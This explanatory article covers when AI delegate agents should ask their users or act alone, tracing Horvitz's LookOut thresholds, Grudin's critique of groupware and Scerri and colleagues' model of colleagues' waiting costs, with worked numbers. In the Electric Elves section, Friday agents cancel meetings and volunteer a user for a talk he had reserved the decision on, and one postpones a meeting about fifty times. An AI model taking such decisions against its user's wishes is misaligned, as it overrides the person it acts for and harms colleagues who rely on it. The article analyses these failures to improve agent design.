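# AI delegates that wait for their users: who bears the cost of the delay

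## The delegate, its user and the people who wait

An AI delegate is a software agent that acts for one person, its user or principal, in dealings with other people. It answers mail in the user's name, accepts or declines invitations, and arranges and reschedules meetings. The user usually knows things that the delegate does not, such as whether she can still make an appointment or which of two promises matters more to her, and often the delegate can learn them only by asking. Asking leaves the decision to the user, but it takes time, and someone else may be waiting until she replies. Researchers wrote rules for when to ask into office software in the late 1990s, and they have returned to the problem now that language models have made such agents common.

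Six colleagues are waiting to start a ten o'clock meeting that cannot begin without a seventh, who is late and does not answer her phone. Her delegate has her calendar, the invitation and perhaps an old location reading. It can send her a question and wait for the reply, or act on its own estimate and tell the six whether she is coming. It can also announce that the meeting will start fifteen minutes later, which leaves open whether she will come but lets people go back to their desks. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) builds a theory around a very similar situation, which had happened to users of the Electric Elves, a set of office agents at the University of Southern California.

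The six colleagues are third parties because the delegate's choice affects them but they do not direct it. Any delegates of their own are third parties too. A delegate defers when it leaves the decision to its principal and waits for the answer. Meanwhile, a wait cost builds up, which is the loss others suffer while the decision is unmade. Scerri and colleagues model this cost as a quantity that never falls and that stops growing at some deadline. Once the meeting time has passed, for example, the six lose nothing more. The cost also depends on what people are waiting for, so a slow reply about a meeting three weeks away holds nobody up.

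The case for deferring rests on the quality gap, which is how much better the user's decision is likely to be than the delegate's. The user knows whether she is in a taxi round the corner or stuck at an airport, while the delegate has to guess. Scerri and colleagues compute the expected quality of a decision by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability, so the gap is wide where the delegate is likely to be wrong, and wider still where a mistake would be serious. The gap can also shrink during the wait. For example, a new location reading at five past ten may give the delegate nearly all the information the user could have provided.

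The fifteen-minute postponement is a coordination change, an action that alters the joint plan to gain time but inconveniences the others. The model describes it by how long it delays the pressure to decide and how much immediate loss it causes. For instance, the six may have had plans for the end of the hour. A delegate can also combine its options in a planned sequence, called a transfer-of-control strategy. It might ask the user, wait five minutes for a reply, postpone, and decide alone only if the user still hasn't replied.

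### Three kinds of loss

When a delegate hesitates, other people lose time. In the meeting room, the six bear nearly all of that loss, though the user may later lose some goodwill.

A delegate that acts without asking its user may make the wrong commitment, which can harm either her or the people waiting. If it cancels the meeting and she walks in at six minutes past, the others have left and she has lost her meeting. If it promises that she is on her way when she is not, the six wait longer than they would have with no message.

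The third loss, interruption, falls on the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the burden of being notified from the time spent answering. The distinction matters because a delegate can withdraw a question. In the paper's model, an agent keeps searching for the missing information while its question is pending, and if it finds the answer first, the user has been notified but doesn't have to answer. The delegate in the scene could likewise message the user, keep checking her location, and drop the question once a reading settles it.

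Wang and colleagues also study the case where one person has several agents at work, whose questions queue for the same attention. They prove that no policy that considers each task separately can be optimal, because the right question to answer first depends on everything else in the queue. The six colleagues might therefore be waiting because the user is busy with a question from another of her own agents. The model adds a penalty for every unfinished task in each period, at a rate that reflects the task's urgency. But the rate doesn't distinguish between the people affected by the delay. The same number could represent the user's impatience or six people's lost morning, and the optimal policy would be the same.

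No delegate can minimize interruptions, waiting and wrong commitments all at once. Asking the user more questions protects them from wrong commitments, because the user knows more than the delegate, but it also interrupts the user more often and keeps the other people in the room waiting longer.

### LookOut and its thresholds

The rule that later work keeps citing comes from LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that ran on top of Outlook's mail and calendar. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes how LookOut worked. When the user opened a message, the program searched the text for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment, which the user could correct and save. If the message was too vague to give a day and hour, the program showed a likely week and left the rest to the user.

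Before doing any of this, LookOut estimated whether the user wanted it. It used a text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. When the user opened a message, the classifier estimated the probability p that they wanted to schedule something or look at the calendar. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or go ahead.

Leave asking aside for a moment. The user either wants the service or does not, and the program either acts or does not, which makes four outcomes. Horvitz gave each a utility between 0 and 1 and weighted them by probability:

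EU(act) = p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

EU(nothing) = p · u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(nothing, unwanted)

Plotted against p, these are two straight lines. They cross at a threshold, p*, above which acting is the better choice. Setting the two expressions equal gives its value. Let B be the user's benefit from a wanted action, compared with no action, and let H be the harm to her from an unwanted one, again compared with no action. Then

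p* = H / (H + B)

If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act whenever it is more than 50% sure that the user wants the action. If the harm is three times the benefit, it should wait until it is 75% sure.

Asking adds two more utilities, one for a question to a user who wants the service and one for a question to a user who does not. A needless question usually bothers people less than a needless action, and a question before a wanted action is usually worth a little less than the action alone. The line for asking is therefore flatter than the line for acting, and it can be the highest of the three in the middle of the range. This produces two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one. If questions are irritating enough, the line for asking falls below the point where the other two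 cross, and the program never asks.

The thresholds change with circumstances. The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted pop-up does more harm then, and falls when the user is in a hurry and would lose more if help didn't come. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a companion paper by Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), assigned a cost to each pairing of an alert with a state of attention, and took the expected cost over the states the user might be in. LookOut's users could also set the utilities themselves or set the two thresholds directly.

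All of these quantities describe the user. Horvitz wrote that an agent should act on its own only when that has "greater expected value than inaction for the user". Considering only the user was sensible for LookOut, because the program worked on the user's own screen and calendar, its output was a draft, and a bad guess took a few clicks to fix. If the user ignored a question, an animated assistant made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz had in mind a "courteous butler" who notices that someone is busy and gets out of the way.

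In the meeting room, that courtesy leaves six people sitting at a table. When LookOut did nothing, everybody was roughly where they would have been without it, but each minute the late user's delegate does nothing takes up more of other people's time. This difference appears as soon as software deals with other people on the user's behalf. The scheduling assistant in *Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017), for example, e-mailed the invitees itself.

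Under the rule, a considerate user could account for her colleagues' waiting by assigning a lower utility to inaction, so that the program acts sooner. But their time would then count for only as much as she decides it should. The four utilities also don't reflect how long her colleagues have been waiting. Horvitz did consider utilities that change with time, but the delay he measured was the few seconds a user spends reading a message before an offer of help becomes welcome.

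Scerri and colleagues made this complaint more generally. They argued that earlier rules, including those in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, mostly considered only one agent and one user, and so ignored how a delay harms the rest of a team. Those rules also handed over control once and for all, with no plan for a user who never replies.

Much of the recent work on language-model agents still measures the burden of a question only by its effect on the user. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model estimates how much an answer would improve its final choice, subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is positive. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions, which is good evidence that it uses questions efficiently. The penalty represents the user's time and effort, and nobody is kept waiting in any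 of the tasks (guessing games, diagnosis from recorded chats, flight choice and online shopping). *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) caps the number of questions and values each unit of attention at the reward "a user would give up" to save it.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey, offers the most elaborate version, extending Horvitz's principle to agents that can stay silent, ask, assist or act. Its utility formula adds the task's immediate benefit to the user's long-term benefit and subtracts terms for interruption, questioning, wrong execution and loss of privacy. The six colleagues could be counted under "task benefit", but no term stands for their waiting. The framework even gives silence a bonus, because an agent that holds back can observe more and step in later. That is right for an assistant watching a screen, but with six people in a room, the extra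 observation keeps somebody waiting.

### Who does the work and who gets the benefit

Jonathan Grudin described the same imbalance a decade before LookOut, in software with no agent. *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin, 1988), on computer-supported cooperative work, opens with automatic meeting scheduling. The person calling a meeting names the participants, and the system checks everyone's electronic calendar and picks a time when all are free. People hardly used it, even though it seemed to benefit everyone.

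The feature works only if everyone keeps an electronic calendar. In Susan Ehrlich's studies, which Grudin drew on, the calendars were used mainly by managers and executives, whose secretaries kept them up to date. Their subordinates mostly did not bother, so the program would treat every hour in a subordinate's empty calendar as open and book a clash. Managers' calendars were also unreliable because, as Ehrlich put it, their "free time is never really free". The manager who called the meeting stood to gain, while the subordinates had to do extra work for little benefit.

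Grudin found the same pattern in voice annotation, which is quick for the speaker and slow for the listener, and in project-management software, which gives managers information that everyone else must type in. In one company, when employees reported priority problems, the system demanded progress reports to be forwarded to the chief executive, so employees stopped reporting problems. When the system flagged their silence, they wrote small programs that opened files and changed the dates, and management eventually withdrew the product. Grudin explained that firms kept building such systems because the managers who approved them could picture the benefit to people like themselves but overlooked the work they were creating for others. He made an exception for e-mail because everyone both sends and receives it.

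Grudin asked whether a tool is worth having if it takes an hour a week from each member of a group and saves one person an hour a week, and whether the answer changes if that person is the group's manager or the vice president for research. He gave no figure, and he thought collective benefit was hard to measure. He preferred to make sure that everyone gained directly from the tool, or at least to cut the extra work or reward people for doing it.

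The later use of shared calendars mostly supported Grudin's argument. In *Discretionary Adoption of Group Support Software*, Leysia Palen and Jonathan Grudin studied Microsoft and Sun Microsystems in the mid-1990s and estimated shared calendar use at 75% or more in both companies, though management had not required it. The estimate is rough because it rests on what survey respondents said about the people they worked with. By then the software had features that ordinary employees wanted for themselves, such as automatic reminders, which 93% of the Microsoft developers who responded rated as important. Peer pressure also contributed, and half or more of the respondents at each company said they felt it. People were happy to let colleagues see when they were free, but they still chose meeting times themselves and normally used automatic time-picking, the feature Grudin had started from, only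 for very large meetings.

The subordinates of 1988 could defend themselves by leaving their calendars empty, which made the scheduler fail. The six colleagues have no such defence, because a delegate is useful without their cooperation. Its user alone decides whether to switch it on and benefits at once. A product can therefore sell well while other people bear part of the burden, and they may have nowhere to complain. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found plainly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the artefacts it examined, but seldom any notice to those people or any way for them to challenge what an agent had done. Grudin's e-mail exception is somewhat reassuring if all seven people in the meeting have delegates and run late about equally often, since each then waits about as much as the others. But if one of them is a manager who is late every week, the others wait for the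 manager and not the other way round.

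## Electric Elves: office agents that waited too long, then acted too soon

In June 2000, a research group led by the computer scientist Milind Tambe at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began using the Electric Elves, office agents it had built itself. Each member had one agent as a delegate, called Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, which ran around the clock. Scerri and colleagues report ten users between June and December, usually with five to ten Fridays running at once.

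Friday's most frequent and hardest task was to judge whether its user would get to a meeting on time. If not, it could postpone the meeting, cancel it, or announce that the user wasn't coming. It then notified the other Fridays, which notified their own users. It could also order lunch, post its user's location on a web page, and volunteer its user for the weekly research talk.

*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes how Friday, the user's software agent, tracked where she was. Friday read her calendar and checked for activity on her computer. It located her by infrared signals inside the building and, outside, by a GPS receiver attached to a Palm VII, a hand-held organiser with a wireless connection. When these sources suggested that she would miss the start of a meeting, Friday sent a message to her phone or Palm asking whether to cancel the meeting, postpone it,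 or let the others begin without her.

These readings still left Friday guessing at what she intended, and it could not keep asking her all day.

### Learning when to ask

The first version of Friday learned from its user when to consult her. The researchers borrowed the method from CAP, an earlier program that advised people on scheduling meetings. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts, such as the time and place of the meeting, the number of attendees and the user's current location. It asked the user what to do and whether she wanted it to make similar decisions on its own in future.

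A standard learning algorithm called C4.5 used the answers to build two decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple tests on the recorded facts. One tree predicted what the user would choose, and the other predicted whether she would want Friday to consult her. If the second tree predicted that she would not, Friday carried out the choice that the first tree had predicted.

Early results looked good but were few. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) reports a two-week trial with five people and gives results for two of the more experienced ones. One user's agent stopped making mistakes after ten meetings, and that user let it decide everything. The other user chose a different remedy almost every time. That agent was still making mistakes after ten meetings, so its user gave it no freedom. Both people reacted sensibly, but ten or twenty meetings are very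 few for an algorithm that has a dozen facts to choose among. It can easily find a rule that fits all the past cases by accident and fails on the next one.

The trees had another limitation that more data would not have fixed. The recorded facts included the number of people attending, but the trees learned to reproduce only the user's own answers. Her colleagues never got to say whether they preferred a quick guess from Friday or a slow answer from her.

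When Friday met a decision that its user had reserved for herself, it sent her the question and waited, with no time limit. Meanwhile, the others sat in the meeting room and heard nothing. According to Scerri and colleagues, they "would end up completely wasting their time". Chalupsky and colleagues attributed the problem to users who would not let Friday make certain decisions but were sometimes out of reach when those decisions came up. A user is likely to be late and out of reach at the same time, since a flight or an earlier meeting that overruns can cause both. A delegate that always defers will therefore tend to get no reply in just the cases where other people most need one. The delay wastes her colleagues' time but has little effect on the user, who only ticked a box some weeks earlier.

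### Five minutes, then act

The researchers responded with a time limit. If the user did not answer within five minutes, Friday followed the first tree and acted alone. This helped, and the group began to run the system day and night. The system then had what Scerri and colleagues call "some dramatic failures", and they describe four of them.

Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division because C4.5 had generalised too broadly from its training examples and produced a rule that was wrong for this case. Tambe and the director both lost the meeting, and Tambe perhaps lost some of the director's goodwill. A mistaken cancellation is also hard to undo, because the other party may have filled the time before anyone notices.

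David Pynadath's agent, Friday, cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting. Pynadath had not replied within five minutes, so the agent had to decide on its own. Nearly all of the inconvenience fell on other people, including anyone who had prepared a talk. The cancellation was also needless, since the group could have met without him.

A third agent postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, for a total of about four hours. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned. Its decision tree evaluated each postponement separately, without accounting for the earlier ones, and any one of them may well have been what the user would have chosen. Together, they left the other participants with no firm start time to plan around, while the user kept her place in the meeting and lost nothing.

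Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation that he was unwilling to give. Chalupsky and colleagues seem to describe the same incident without naming him. They say that the agent asked first but got no answer, so it had to follow a rule that C4.5 had learned from a handful of cases. This time the burden fell on the user, who had to prepare a talk or withdraw awkwardly, while his colleagues gained a reluctant speaker. Nobody was sitting in a room waiting for the answer. When the group filled its presentation slots by auction, bids could come in over several days, so a delegate could leave such a question open until the evening without harming anyone.

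The time-out explains only two of the four, the research meeting and the unwilling presenter. In both, it let Friday make decisions that the user had wanted to keep, though Friday had little more information after five minutes than when it asked. If a user withheld permission because the agent kept guessing wrong, as the second user in the early trial seems to have done, the time-out made the agent act where its guesses were worst. The endless postponement came from a rule that worked as learned, and a different time limit would not have stopped it.

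Scerri and colleagues draw much the same distinctions. Friday should have considered how much harm a wrong cancellation would do. When the user hadn't replied, it could have given her more time by postponing the meeting, which would have done little harm. It should also have planned ahead, so that it made one longer delay instead of fifty short ones. They concede that decision trees might in theory have learned all this, but only from a very large amount of training data. Some of that data would have had to come from further mistakes, which would have harmed the people invited to the meetings.

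### The second version in use

The group replaced the trees with a planner that weighed colleagues' waiting against the risk of a wrong decision. Chalupsky and colleagues give an example of its behaviour. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks her what to do and keeps waiting past the scheduled start. If she still isn't there five minutes after the start, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes on its own. The others still lose five minutes, but then they learn that they can leave and when to come back. The user has ten minutes to answer instead of five, and if she doesn't, the agent takes a step she can accept.

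The agents sometimes worked without asking their users anything. *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace*, a 2001 news item from the USC Viterbi engineering school, describes how Tambe went to the airport to pick up a visitor and got stuck in traffic. His Friday agent determined from GPS data that he would not be back in time and postponed the meeting while he was driving.

Users could also set fixed rules for their agents. Some forbade Friday to move a meeting to lunchtime, and some forbade it to act alone in certain situations. For example, a user who always answered questions at her desk could require Friday to ask her whenever she was there. If she then ignored a question, her colleagues would be left waiting, as they had been with the first version. Users entered only ten distinct rules in total, so this was a modest addition, but it gave the people waiting for a user no control over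 her agent.

Two papers give different figures for how often the agents intervened. Scerri and colleagues report that the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings in seven months, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half of the meetings were late or did not take place as planned, including regular meetings cancelled because someone was travelling, and the agents made half or more of these changes on their own. Chalupsky and colleagues report that 285 of 1,128 monitored meetings, about a quarter, were rescheduled, 230 of them automatically and 55 by hand. Neither paper explains the difference, though some of it may come from counting, since a meeting with four users could count once or four times. In both accounts, the agents often acted alone and people still stepped in regularly.

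If a meeting would have started fifteen minutes late anyway, announcing a postponement saves everyone the wait. But the agents may also have postponed meetings that would otherwise have started on time with one person absent. Telling these cases apart would require records of when meetings actually started, with and without the agents, and neither paper has them. Chalupsky and colleagues say that people spent less time waiting in meeting rooms, but give no measurements. They also say that members of the group almost stopped e-mailing one another about running late, which is easier to believe on the word of people who were there.

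The auctions for the weekly research talk worked well too. Each Friday agent could bid for its user by stating whether the user was able and willing to speak, and another agent decided when to stop waiting for bids and name a speaker. Waiting longer brought in more bids but left the speaker less time to prepare. In five of the seven auctions that Scerri and colleagues list, this agent chose the speaker by itself, once when only four of the nine members had bid. People decided the other two because of special circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

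The researchers later found that three lines of code could replace the planner for this job. The code left the decision with the human team leader for a set period, then let the agent choose. When the researchers replayed the logs of three auctions, this rule closed them within a few hours of the planner's times. The old time-out followed the same pattern, in which the agent asked a question and then decided on its own. The pattern worked here because the agent waited days instead of minutes and had enough bids by the end to choose well. It also helped that the auctions varied little from week to week, whereas the harm from waiting for a late colleague changes from meeting to meeting.

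### How much the good record proves

For Scerri and colleagues, the strongest evidence for the new version is that none of the four failures happened again after it replaced the trees. Its remaining mistakes were typically small, such as passing a decision to the user a few minutes sooner than necessary.

This is good evidence that they had repaired the faults they knew about. One repair effectively ruled out a fourth postponement of the same meeting, so no Friday agent could have postponed one fifty times. The record is weaker evidence about faults that nobody had yet run into. The researchers also did not run the two versions side by side. Chalupsky and colleagues mention interruptions for bug fixes and improvements over the same months, and any of these could have contributed to the results.

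The users were also unusual, because Tambe's group was using "themselves as guinea pigs", as USC Viterbi put it. Tambe, Pynadath and Paul Scerri each had a Friday, and together wrote the main evaluation. People who have built a system know why it has done something odd and have reasons to be patient with it. That makes their reports of failures, such as the cancelled meeting with the director, more credible, since they had no reason to invent them. Their statement that most users felt comfortable with their agents deserves more caution. It comes from a single research group and covers only the people who had agents, not any visitors or managers whose meetings the agents moved. Inside the group, the burdens may have evened out somewhat, because everyone had a Friday and anyone could be late. But the group's leader was also the person whose agent had made two of the four mistakes, and junior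 colleagues may have been reluctant to complain about that.

### Arriving early to satisfy the agent

Some users began arriving a minute or two early, in case their Friday decided that they were late and postponed the meeting. People usually overlook a colleague who is a minute late, but these users evidently did not trust their agents to do the same. They gave up a little time every day and their colleagues benefited, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. The habit also makes the agents' good record harder to interpret, because an agent had no opportunity to make a mistake when its user was already in the room.

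The loss of privacy was a bigger burden for the users. Scerri and colleagues report that people felt they had less privacy when their agents tracked them and posted their location on the web. Users also worried about the security of the credit card numbers that the agents used to order lunch. The web page was still popular because it saved people from having to look for one another. Jonathan Grudin had described office software in which subordinates did extra work for a manager's benefit. Here each user gave up some privacy, and much of the benefit went to whoever was looking for her. The tracking also allowed Friday to act without asking, since a delegate with less information about its user has to ask or guess more often. Without a GPS reading from the airport road, Tambe's agent would have had to message him while he was driving and keep his colleagues waiting for the reply.

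Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) returned to the project in *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why*. They had set out to study how software agents coordinate, but met problems they had not anticipated, including privacy, social norms and when an agent should act alone. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, lists the case as "Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms".

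Privacy was also an obstacle when DARPA, the American defence research agency that had funded the work, liked the results enough to ask for a version for its own offices. The office agents needed detailed calendar information and access to internal services, and a defence agency had good reason to hesitate over both. The researchers instead offered DARPA a travel assistant that could run entirely outside the organisation.

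## How to price teammates' waiting time

The planner that replaced Friday's decision trees had to put a value on the time teammates lose while a question goes unanswered, which the trees had left out. Scerri and colleagues set out the calculation in a general model of an agent, its user and their team, and built the planner to follow it. The agent looks for the sequence of actions with the highest expected utility for the team as a whole.

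### Four quantities and a notation

In the model, Qᵤ(t) is how good the decision would be if the user made it at time t, and Qₐ(t) is how good it would be if the agent did. The probability density of the user's reply time is p(t), so its integral over the first five minutes is the chance that she replies within five minutes. W(t) is the wait cost that has built up by time t. A coordination change sets the clock back by v minutes and has an immediate cost c.

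Each strategy has a short code. A means the agent decides, H means the human user has control, and D means a coordination change such as a postponement. A number in parentheses is a time limit, so H(5)A means the agent asks the user, gives her five minutes to answer and then decides alone. Friday's first version used this time-out rule. If the code has no number, the agent switches at the time that gives the best result.

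If the agent decides at once, the team gets the quality of that decision, less any wait cost that has already built up:

EU(A) = Qₐ(0) − W(0)

If the agent asks and then waits for as long as the user takes, each possible reply time contributes the quality of her decision less the wait cost at that moment, weighted by its probability:

EU(H) = ∫(0→∞) p(t) · (Qᵤ(t) − W(t)) dt

W stops growing at the deadline, so a reply that comes later costs no more than one that comes exactly then.

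With a time limit T, the agent decides in all the cases where the user has not replied by T. Let S(T) be the probability of that. Then

EU(HA) = ∫(0→T) p(t) · (Qᵤ(t) − W(t)) dt + S(T) · (Qₐ(T) − W(T))

Under HDA, the agent asks, postpones at time Δ while the question stays open, and decides alone at T. After the postponement, the wait cost grows as it would have done v minutes earlier. By time t it comes to

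V(t) = W(Δ) + W(t − v) − W(Δ − v)

This is the cost from before the postponement plus the cost added since then on the turned-back clock. (The paper's table of equations has these signs, but a formula in its running text has two of them the wrong way round, which would make waiting after a postponement a gain.) The whole strategy is worth

EU(HDA) = ∫(0→Δ) p(t) · (Qᵤ(t) − W(t)) dt + ∫(Δ→T) p(t) · (Qᵤ(t) − V(t) − c) dt + S(T) · (Qₐ(T) − V(T) − c)

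### The meeting room in numbers

In the example of colleagues waiting for a late user, suppose that her decision is worth 20 units more than her delegate's and that only she benefits. Each waiting colleague loses 1 unit a minute. The user's reply time is exponentially distributed with a mean of m minutes, so her chance of replying in the next minute is the same however long they have already waited.

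Scerri and colleagues add everyone's gains and losses into one team total, so a unit lost by a colleague counts the same as a unit gained by the user. To see how much depends on that choice, multiply the colleagues' losses by a weight β. At β = 0 their time counts for nothing, and at β = 1 it counts equally. With n colleagues in the room, asking and waiting beats acting at once by

20 − β · n · m

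The delegate should therefore ask whenever β · n · m is less than 20.

The paper estimates m at about five minutes for users answering a dialog box on their office computer and about an hour for users answering a message on a Palm organiser. The choice of device can matter more than the number of colleagues waiting. At five minutes and β = 1, three colleagues lose 15 units on average, so the delegate should ask. Six colleagues lose 30, so it should act unless β is below 2/3. At an hour, a single colleague loses 60 units, so it should act unless β is below 1/3.

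At β = 0 the delegate always asks, however many people are waiting. Rules that charge a fixed price for each question come close to this. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes another such rule, in which a model defers when its expected loss exceeds the expert's plus the cost of a query.

Now give the delegate a third option. It announces a 15-minute postponement as soon as it asks the question, at a price of 1 unit to each of the six colleagues. They go back to their desks and lose nothing more during the fifteen minutes. If the user still hasn't replied by then, the delegate decides alone. In the formula for HDA, this means that Δ is 0, T and v are both 15, and c is 6β. A user who replies in five minutes on average will reply within fifteen with probability 1 − e⁻³, or about 0.95. The gain over acting at once is therefore

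0.95 × 20 − 6β = 19 − 6β

Open-ended asking is worth 20 − 30β to the same six people and their user. The postponement is better for any β above about 0.04. It also beats acting at once until β passes 3, so people who disagree strongly about how much colleagues' time should count can still agree to postpone. With six colleagues and β = 1, the three options compare as follows, taking acting at once as zero:

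| Average reply time | Ask and wait | Ask, postpone 15 minutes, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | +17 | +14 |
| 5 minutes | −10 | +13 |
| 1 hour | −340 | −1.6 |

The postponement is unnecessary if the user answers in half a minute. A user who takes an hour on average has only a 22% chance of answering within fifteen minutes, so the colleagues would lose 6 units for an expected benefit of 4.4.

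The five-minute postponement does so well because it is priced at one unit per person. That is reasonable for people with free time after the meeting, but someone who has to leave on the hour might lose 10 units. If all six people had to leave on the hour, the price would be 60 units and the delegate should act at once.

### When a time-out makes sense

H(5)A looks like a sensible compromise between asking and acting, but under the assumptions above it is never the best choice. With a time limit of T minutes, the gain over acting at once is

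(1 − e^(−T/m)) · (20 − β · n · m)

The first factor is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the second is the gain from asking with no time limit. A time limit therefore loses part of the gain when asking is worthwhile, and when it isn't, the limit only reduces a loss that not asking would avoid. For a user at her desk with three colleagues waiting, asking with a five-minute limit is worth 3.2 units, while waiting indefinitely is worth 5. With six colleagues waiting, asking with the five-minute limit loses 6.3 units compared with acting at once.

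If waiting was right at ten o'clock, it is still right at five past if the user hasn't replied. Her reply is still five minutes away on average, and her colleagues still lose the same amount per minute. The delegate can't recover the minutes already lost, so they don't affect the choice.

Scerri and colleagues put the general condition in their first lemma. Adding a final A to a strategy improves it if and only if, at some time t before the deadline,

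(expected wait cost when the user replies) − W(t) > Qᵤ(t) − Qₐ(t)

The left side is the team's expected further cost if the agent keeps waiting, and the right side is the quality gap. The expectation must cover only cases where the user has not replied by t, including those where she replies after the deadline or never. The paper's integral stops at the deadline, so the cases of late or no reply must be added. If the further cost ever exceeds the gap, the agent should eventually take the decision back.

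Deciding when to stop waiting is easier if the delegate looks one minute ahead. It should keep waiting as long as the chance of a reply in the next minute, multiplied by the quality gap, is greater than the loss from waiting that minute. The result of this comparison can change during the wait.

The loss per minute may rise as the wait goes on. Colleagues who chat happily for three minutes may be missing other work after fifteen. Suppose three people each lose 1 unit a minute at first, and each person's rate rises by 0.1 every minute. With the user at her desk, the expected gain from waiting is 20/5, or 4 units a minute. The colleagues' combined loss starts at 3 units a minute and reaches 4 after three minutes and twenty seconds. The delegate should then decide alone.

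In the paper's main calculations, wait costs rise exponentially. Scerri and colleagues chose this function to reflect the idea that a big delay is much worse than a small one. They say a polynomial would also have worked, but an exponential made the mathematics cleaner. An exponential also guarantees that open-ended waiting eventually becomes intolerable if the deadline is far enough away. But real losses can grow more slowly as time passes, for instance when the people in the room give up on the latecomer and start the meeting.

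The chance of a reply may also fall as time passes. Suppose the delegate thinks the user is equally likely to be at her desk, where she takes five minutes on average to reply, or out with her Palm, where she takes an hour. One colleague is waiting and loses 1 unit a minute. At first, the chance of a reply in the next minute is about 11%, which is worth 2.2 units, so the delegate should wait. But each silent minute makes it more likely that she is out. After about eight minutes, the chance has fallen to 5%, worth 1 unit, and the delegate should stop waiting, even though the colleague still loses only 1 unit a minute.

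Data on e-mail suggest that the rate of reply commonly falls the longer a message waits. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015) found that half of replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day, and that the most common reply time was two minutes. If the rate were constant and half of replies still came within 47 minutes, 90% would arrive in about two and a half hours. If the share that came within a day was only slightly above 90%, the average rate of reply after the first 47 minutes was about a tenth of the rate before. These figures leave out messages that nobody ever answered, and including them would make the decline steeper.

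*Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* tests two descriptions of these waiting times, a power law and a log-normal distribution. Under both, the chance of a reply in the next minute eventually falls. The data are less reliable because they don't record which messages were replies. If someone writes three days later about something else, the analysis counts that message as a reply.

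A user who sees that her colleagues are waiting may answer a delegate's question faster than she would ordinary e-mail. Scerri and colleagues considered a constant response rate a reasonable approximation for people who move around a lot. Their planner also changed the rate when the user's location changed, which accounts for some of the decline. But a delegate that can't tell where its user is has to learn from her silence. Tambe's group later worked on planning methods for this uncertainty. In *Exploiting Belief Bounds*, Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe (2005) made two of the fastest exact algorithms about ten times faster, and one intended use was rescheduling meetings.

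### How many postponements

The second lemma says when to add a postponement to a strategy. It is worthwhile if it reduces the expected wait cost by more than its price:

∫ p(t) · W(t) dt − ∫ p(t) · V(t) dt > c

Scerri and colleagues calculated the left side for exponentially rising costs and found it was largest when the chance of a reply was neither very low nor very high. The meeting room example shows the same pattern with steady costs. With six colleagues and β = 1, postponing is the best of the three options when the average reply time is between about one and 42 minutes.

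A delegate that has postponed once and heard nothing must decide whether to postpone again. If the user's reply rate is constant and every postponement costs the same, the calculation never changes, so the delegate will keep postponing, much like the Friday delegate that postponed one meeting almost fifty times. Looking further ahead would not help if the cost really stayed the same, because an endless series of postponements would then be the best plan.

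The price rises with each postponement, because each delay annoys people more than the last. Suppose it doubles each time, from 1 unit per colleague to 2 and then 4. With six colleagues, the first three postponements are priced at 6, 12 and 24 units. Each has an expected benefit of 19 units, so the delegate should postpone at most twice. If the price rose by only a quarter each time, the sixth postponement would still be worthwhile, at 18.3 units.

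More generally, the third lemma states that for every whole number K, some combination of wait costs, reply probabilities and decision qualities makes a strategy with exactly K coordination changes the best one. A designer therefore can't prove that two postponements are always enough. The right limit depends on how quickly people lose patience, which someone has to find out or guess.

### From the formula to a working planner

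The formulas treat one decision with fixed probabilities, but Friday's user kept moving around while Friday waited, so the researchers used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty. It specifies the possible situations (called states), the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. An algorithm called value iteration then finds the best action for every state by adding the immediate reward to the expected value of what follows.

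For each meeting, Friday's process had 2,800 states. A state combined the time relative to the meeting, the originally scheduled time, the user's location, the meeting's status, who had control of the decision and any reply from the user. Most of the states came from dividing time very finely. In each state, Friday could ask, wait, postpone, or announce that the user would or wouldn't attend. Because the process included the chance that the user would walk from her office to the meeting room in the next few minutes, waiting could be useful even if she never answered.

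The reward function converted the model's four quantities into rewards and penalties. Friday earned a reward for getting an answer from the user, on the assumption that her answer would be right. If she asked for fifteen more minutes, the plan had her arriving fifteen minutes late. Friday also earned a reward if the meeting took place, and another if the user was there. It was penalized for contacting her, more for a phone message than for a dialog box on her screen.

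Two penalties accounted for the colleagues' interests. The penalty for making them wait grew with the user's expected lateness. The penalty for rescheduling depended on the number of people attending, the length of the delay, how soon the meeting was due and how often Friday had already moved it. To ban a fourth postponement, the researchers manually set its penalty to infinity, which the formula would not have produced.

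Users could set fixed rules, which the paper calls constraints, that overrode these prices. A constraint could forbid or require a state or an action. The plan had to have zero probability of entering a forbidden state and be certain to reach a required one. If the constraints ruled out every action in a state, the planner treated that state as forbidden and avoided any earlier action that might lead to it.

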